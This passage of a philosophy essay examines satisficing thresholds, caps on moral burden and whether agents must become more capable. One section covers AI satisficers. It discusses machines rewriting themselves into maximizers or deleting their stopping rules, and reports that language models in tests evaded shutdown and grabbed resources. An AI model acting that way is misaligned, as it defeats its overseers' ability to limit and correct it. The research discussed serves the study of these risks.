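| People saved per hour | Hours owed if every hour counts the same | Hours owed if the weight of an hour doubles every 200 hours |
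|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Agent B) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 5 (Agent C) | 2,000 | 1,130 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The sudden jump disappears. An agent four times as fast as B owes 200 hours instead of the whole year, and C can stop after about 1,130 hours, when an hour weighs 50 times as much as the first. But the agent who saves 500 people an hour still has to do the most good possible, because saving 500 people is worth even the last hour of the year, which weighs about a thousand times as much as the first. On these figures, the same is true of any agent who saves more than about 102 people an hour.

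Wessels accepts that obligations can still accumulate past any limit under the discount, only more slowly. Weber's reply also helps the richest donors least, because their money takes longest to run out. A billionaire who has given away €50 a million times still has 95% of the fortune and will hardly notice the next €50.

### A cap on the total burden

A more direct way to protect capable agents is to cap the hours of work that the ratio rule can require. With a cap of 200 hours, A and B would still owe nothing, and C would owe 1,000 rescues instead of 10,000. The agent who saves 500 people an hour would owe 100,000. C and this faster agent would each owe a tenth of what they could do, so greater speed would no longer raise the threshold to the most an agent can do.

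Wessels finds a cap of this kind too simple. No matter how badly off people are or how much they have already done, they would be obliged to endure one more moment of pain if doing so would prevent a great enough disaster.

Weber gives a case in which morality seems to require someone to give up their life. A person stuck on a railway track can survive an oncoming express train only by blowing it up, which would kill most of the passengers. The person must let the train hit them. Weber adds that people may not kill a stranger to take a drug that both need to survive. These judgments are hard to dispute, but they concern killing, and a defender of the cap could apply it only to duties to help. Many non-consequentialists would be happy to do that, but consequentialists would find it harder to justify treating duties to help differently from duties not to kill.

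We could instead set the cap very high. In a note, Slater reports Elizabeth Ashford's view that morality may sometimes require people to hack off their own leg with a blunt machete. A cap that allowed demands this extreme would do little for donors who object to having to give away most of their income.

A cap that gives way when the stakes are high enough may not protect a sufficiently capable agent, for whom the stakes are always high. Once the agent who saves 500 people an hour has worked its 200 hours, 500 people will die if it rests for the next hour instead of working. If that is enough to lift the cap, it is enough in every later hour too, and the agent again has to work all year. If it isn't, the cap permits the agent to let 500 people die for an hour's rest. A satisficer who wants to spare such an agent has to accept the second result, at least for ordinary emergencies.

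### Demands on agents who do not exist

York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, argues against the idea that a moral theory is not very demanding if it makes extreme demands only on imaginary agents. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, suggested that his theory was not so demanding because people could do little to help distant strangers. Murphy replied that circumstances might change. York adds that it would be strange for utilitarianism to be true in Sidgwick's time and become false once people could do more good, so if the theory is too demanding now, it was already flawed then.

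The same reasoning applies to the ratio rule. In a world where nobody is faster than B, a rule set at 0.1 people per hour requires nothing of anyone. If B then became as fast as C, the rule would take up B's whole year. On York's view, we cannot defend the rule by pointing out that nobody is that fast yet, because we have to consider what it would require of someone who was.

But York also argues that extreme demands do not by themselves show that a theory is mistaken, because common-sense morality can make them too. In one example, villagers take turns keeping watch at night and agree that the guard will blow a horn if attackers come, even though doing so will put the guard's life at the greatest risk. A guard who sees attackers has to blow the horn. If attacks are rare, we can say the agreement is not very demanding in general. But if attackers came every few nights, the agreement would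 be extremely demanding, and the guard would still have to blow the horn.

A critic of consequentialism could reply that common sense makes such demands in far fewer possible situations. York thinks this is the most reasonable form of the objection, but doubts that we can compare theories this way with much confidence. York concludes that a burden is excessive only in relation to the reasons for bearing it, not because it exceeds a fixed amount. That conclusion favors a ratio over a cap. The guard example is only a partial parallel for C, however. The guard agreed to the risk and was safer on other nights because the neighbors had agreed to it too, whereas C may never have agreed to save anyone.

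Comparing costs with reasons does not settle how to add up the reasons. York mentions a theory that requires a man to die so that everyone in the world can have a free latte, on the grounds that the total pleasure outweighs the value of his life. Weak agents seldom face such choices because they can reach so few people. But suppose an agent could bring a small pleasure to a billion people with each hour of work. If all those pleasures add up, the ratio rule could require it to spend the whole year providing them. Weber excused the person with the bouquet because one neighbor's enjoyment was too small to matter. With a billion neighbors, that excuse works only if many small pleasures do not add up to something large.

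## Can an agent change what it owes by becoming stronger or staying weak?

People partly choose how capable they become. They decide whether to learn a trade or save money, and those decisions affect how much good they can do later. If the threshold rises with capability, agents therefore have some control over their obligations.

Suppose Agent B, which can save 100 people a year, could take a year-long course. B would save nobody during that year, but afterwards it would work as fast as C and could save 10,000 people a year. Over ten years, B could save at most 1,000 people without the course and 90,000 with it.

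If the threshold is half of what B's current ability allows, B owes help to 500 people over the ten years without the course and to 45,000 with it. B can avoid almost all of the larger requirement by not enrolling.

If the threshold is instead half of what B could achieve by training, B must save 45,000 people whether or not it enrolls. It could save only 1,000 without the course, so it has to spend a year taking it. B can no longer lower its obligation by staying weak, but it also loses the freedom to decide how to spend that year.

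How much work B avoids by staying weak depends on the rule. The table applies several rules to B's ability in each year, assuming that the course takes 2,000 hours and that B owes nothing else while taking it.

| Rule | Hours over ten years if B stays untrained | Hours if B trains, including the course |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 20 people | 4,000 | 2,036 |
| Square root: T = 2√M | 4,000 | 2,360 |
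| Fractional: T = M/2 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Fixed gap: T = M − 20 | 16,000 | 19,964 |
| Ratio of 0.1 people per hour | 0 | 20,000 |

Under a fixed threshold or the square-root rule, an agent who disliked rescue work would enroll at once, because the course cuts its total hours by at least 40%. The fractional rule gives B a mild reason to stay weak. The ratio rule gives it a very strong one, since training would take B from owing nothing to owing every working hour. If we apply the ratio rule to the whole decade instead, B has to enroll, because the course and the nine years of work after it save an average of 4.5 people per hour.

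### Why counting potential ability drives agents toward power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that adding options cannot lower the best expected result an agent can attain, as long as the old options remain available and keep their value. The best result may stay the same, since some new options are useless.

So the offer of a course can raise B's best attainable outcome but never lower it. If the threshold is a fraction of that outcome, every offer either raises what B owes or leaves it unchanged. Accepting an offer is risky, however, because B gives up a year of rescues to take the course, and a bad course would waste that year.

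B may also have to take more than one course. Suppose a second year of training would make B a hundred times faster again. B could then train for two years and save a million people in each of the remaining eight. Half of that total is four million, which would take B 400 years with only the first course, so it has to take both. If every further year of training had the same effect, B's best plan would be to train for nine years and rescue people in the tenth, although it would run out of people to rescue long before then. The rule itself sets no limit on this process, though real training usually has diminishing returns, which would end it sooner.

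### The wish to be powerless

Howdle (2022), in *The Desire for Moral Impotence*, argues that people often want to lack control, since nobody is responsible for what they cannot change. Howdle was responding to fellow Prindle Institute writers Richard Gibson and Nicholas Kreuder, who had discussed the desire to have control.

Howdle puts the cost of saving a life through the most effective charities at about $2,300, roughly half of what the average American spends at restaurants in a year. Howdle feels guilty rather than powerful on learning this, and admits that "my conscience would be clearer" if such charities did not exist. In another example, your younger sibling is drinking too much and will listen only to you. You might well wish someone else had that influence, or persuade yourself that you don't have it.

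Persuading yourself that you are less capable doesn't reduce what you owe, because the money would still save a life and the sibling would still listen. If capability is what a careful person in the agent's position would estimate, self-deception doesn't change the threshold. It is harder to say what someone owes if they deliberately make themselves weaker or turn down a chance to become stronger.

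A surgeon who gets drunk while on call can't operate safely, so perhaps she no longer has a duty to operate. But she did wrong by getting drunk, because being on call meant staying sober. A surgeon who gets drunk on a day off is just as unable to operate and has done nothing wrong. Choosing to be weak is therefore no excuse when the agent already had a duty to keep or acquire the ability.

This does not settle B's case. B's later weakness is no excuse if it had a duty to take the course, but otherwise B has nothing to excuse, so we still need some other way to decide whether it had that duty.

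Giving up an ability usually seems worse than never acquiring it. Suppose B has finished the course and could take a pill that erased everything it learned. Declining the course would have spared B a year of study, but the pill would spare it only the rescues it would otherwise have to carry out. B therefore has a weaker justification for taking the pill than it had for declining the course. A strict consequentialist would disregard this difference and compare only how many people die as a result of each choice.

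People also stay weak for different reasons. One person turns down the course to look after a sick child, and another turns it down to owe less. A rule based only on current ability sets the same low threshold for both. The parent has a good excuse, but it comes from the child's needs and would be just as good if the parent were already highly trained.

### Must people seek the means to do good?

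Some people choose a well-paid career to give much of the money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. At Howdle's price of $2,300 a life, a teacher who gives $5,000 a year saves about two people a year. If the teacher could become a banker and give $250,000 a year, they would save about 109. Changing careers would do for the teacher roughly what the course does for B.

Hurka's duty to develop one's talents would not require this change, because that duty rests on the value of achievement and the teacher may have more talent for teaching. A duty to earn in order to give also takes up much more of a person's life than a duty to take a drug before surgery.

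Bernard Williams's objection from integrity applies here. In his 1973 example, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job at a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. Utilitarianism seems to tell George to accept. Williams thought this treated George's deepest convictions as one more item to add up, when they are part of what makes his life his own.

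The teacher's case is milder, because a person can love teaching without thinking that banking is wrong. If we count the lost vocation as a burden and compare it with 107 more lives a year, the lives will nearly always outweigh it. The objection therefore protects the teacher only if some commitments are exempt from this comparison, and it is hard to say which. Most of us would give much less protection to someone equally devoted to collecting wine, apparently because we think teaching matters more. If so, we are already comparing the value of the projects.

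Power may also change the person who acquires it. Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. A banker who meant to give away half of a large salary may come to need the money. Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance saying he aimed to give his earnings away, and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2023 a New York jury convicted him of defrauding its customers. His case shows that an agent who gains power to do good can do harm on the same scale. It doesn't show that wealth corrupted him, since he might have been equally willing to cheat before he was rich.

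The harm B might do if the course corrupted it matters more than the lost enthusiasm. If the course had a 10% chance of making B selfish, so that it saved nobody, B would still save 81,000 people on average, compared with 1,000 if it stayed untrained. The chance would have to be about 99% to make the course pointless. But if a corrupted B would use its power to kill more than 800,000 people, a 10% chance of corruption would be enough to make staying weak the better choice.

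A philosopher could object that B can choose to stay honest, so its best attainable outcome is still 90,000. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter raised the general problem in 1986 with the case of Professor Procrastinate. He is the best person to review a book and could do it on time, but if he accepted, he would put it off forever. They thought he should decline. Others think he should accept and write the review, since nothing prevents him. Counting only what B would in fact do lets B lower its threshold by having a bad character, but if we count everything B could do, we may tell it to seek power that it will predictably misuse. It seems best to let the danger of misuse affect which powers B seeks and how, without reducing the effort B owes. For example, a banker who expects to be tempted could have the donations deducted before the salary arrives.

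### Artificial agents that aim for enough

Researchers in AI safety became interested in satisficing because a machine that maximized almost anything might seize every resource it could reach. A machine that stopped once it had done enough looked safer. The threshold here is a target for the machine and need not be a moral requirement. But a machine that can change itself faces a version of B's choice.

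Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is a machine that counts paperclips and has an expected target of nine. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 90% of ten is nine. If U is the number of paperclips and E is the average weighted by probability, then:

E(U, if a maximizer is at work) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer is at work)

The maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, while the satisficer sometimes settles for less. So if a satisficer needs a complicated plan to reach its target and can rewrite its own code, it can take a shortcut by turning itself into a maximizer, which then works out the plan.

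The argument assumes that the machine can easily rewrite itself and that other agents won't punish it for being a maximizer. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke resistance. The machine must also expect to miss its target unless it changes. If it is already going to reach the target, it has no reason to change, though it has no reason to avoid changing either.

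Another commenter gave a case in which a satisficer does have to become a maximizer to reach her target. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine and expect an average of 8.5, while as a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect nine. But Sally has to change only because she applies her target to each choice separately. If she chose a complete plan at the start, she could decide to refuse the nine without rewriting herself. She would act like a maximizer in this game but could still settle for less in an easier one.

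We can avoid the problem by defining the target differently. Armstrong's machine aims for an average of at least nine paperclips, so it would accept a gamble with a minuscule chance of an astronomical number if the average were high enough. If paperclips beyond the ninth had no value, the machine would reject that gamble and gain nothing from Sally's tenth paperclip. Armstrong replied, correctly, that such a machine is already a maximizer with a limit on what it values, but a designer would want that limit. The limit doesn't make the machine safe, since it might still build a powerful tool to make its nine paperclips and leave the tool running.

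Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raises a different worry about machines with limited goals. In an example John Danaher explains on the website of the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, a machine is told to make between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips. Bostrom argues that a sensible reasoner is never completely certain it has succeeded, so the machine keeps working to reduce the remaining doubt. It might build a huge computer to look for mistakes it may have missed.

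Suppose the machine is 99% sure, and each check removes nine tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of confidence, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. Because every check adds something, a machine whose only goal is certainty would never stop. If each check also had a drawback that outweighed any gain smaller than 0.05 points, the machine would stop after two. Bostrom's argument thus assumes that further checking has no drawback that matters to the machine, and that the machine has no better use for its resources.

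Designers could also tell the machine to stop at 95% confidence. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* argues that this could work even if the machine can never be sure that it is 95% sure, because a program can stop when a number passes a limit without checking the number again. Commenters added that a machine below the limit would still have reason to become a maximizer, and that one able to rewrite itself might delete the stopping rule. According to Danaher, Bostrom replies that the machine might reach 95% by some method no human would have chosen. Danaher is unsure what to make of so many remote possibilities. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, suggests aversion to risk, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill, all of which would give a machine less reason to accumulate resources first.

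People with a moral threshold face a similar uncertainty. A donor rarely learns whether a donation saved anyone, so a duty to be certain of having saved one person could require endless giving. A careful person's estimate has to be enough here too.

More recent work questions how far such arguments predict what machines will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) proves that power is, in a precise sense, useful for most goals, but also that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction that agents will pursue power is more informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so the proofs do not directly cover satisficers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to argue that we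 cannot predict dangerous power-seeking without substantive assumptions about an agent's motives. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) accepts that the safety concern remains despite such criticisms, but argues that they change what the evidence has to show.

Some of that evidence now comes from language models. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found that models took shortcuts such as evading shutdown or grabbing resources in 5.1% of 1,680 test runs, and considerably more often when they could not finish the task any other way. This fits the point that an agent mainly needs extra means when it would otherwise miss its target, although nobody had designed these models as satisficers. *BioBlue* (2025) reports that over long tasks, models that at first seemed to balance several limited goals came to act more like maximizers of a single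 measure. Armstrong's argument did not require this kind of drift, which involved no decision to change.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) builds satisficing into how a language model answers. The method maximizes one objective and only requires other criteria to reach an acceptable level. The paper does not settle whether this would stop a model from pushing its main objective too far.

### Three possible repairs

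We could stop B from manipulating its threshold by fixing the date at which we measure its capability. If we measure B's ability at the start of the decade, B must save 500 people no matter what it does later, so it has no reason to avoid the course. But if B takes the course, it could save 500 people in 100 hours, and we would again be asking very little of a very capable agent.

It works better to measure at the start what B could achieve by training. That also prevents B from reducing what it owes by delaying. A trained B needs four and a half years to save 45,000 people, so B can put off the course for up to four and a half years and still save that many. If it waits for five, it can save at most 40,000. A rule that recalculated at that point would require B to save only 20,000, and with one year left, only 50. If the date of measurement is fixed, B still owes 45,000 and is at fault for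 falling short.

But a rule that uses a fixed date must allow for bad luck, since B should not owe 45,000 rescues after an accident paralyzes it. We also have to choose the date, and an early one would be harsh. Nearly any healthy 18-year-old has some path to a much more useful career, so a date set at age 18 could hold a 50-year-old waiter to what he could have done as a surgeon.

We could instead count only reasonable opportunities. A two-hour first-aid class would count, while George's job at the weapons laboratory presumably would not. This handles the parent with the sick child, the teacher and the person who has good reason to fear being corrupted. But an opportunity becomes more reasonable the more good it does. If B were going to work full time for ten years anyway, the course would take no extra hours and would save 89,000 more people. It would be hard to call that unreasonable,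 and a second course would have an even stronger case. Counting only reasonable opportunities would exclude some careers, but B would still have to accept one good course after another.

A cap on B's total burden can stop this if training counts toward the cap. Suppose B must do the most good it can in 4,000 hours over the decade. B should spend 2,000 hours on the course and 2,000 on rescues, which saves 10,000 people. A second course would leave no time to save anyone. B also gains nothing by staying weak, because it owes 4,000 hours either way.

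The duty to train then depends on the exact size of the cap. With a cap of 2,000 hours, B could finish the course but would have no time left to save anyone, so it should skip the course and save 100 people. Once the cap passes about 2,020 hours, B has to enroll. Likewise, B may decline the second course at 4,000 hours but must take it at 4,021. Someone who thinks that 10,000 rescues are too few for an agent that could manage 90,000 will want a higher cap, which will soon require B to train again.
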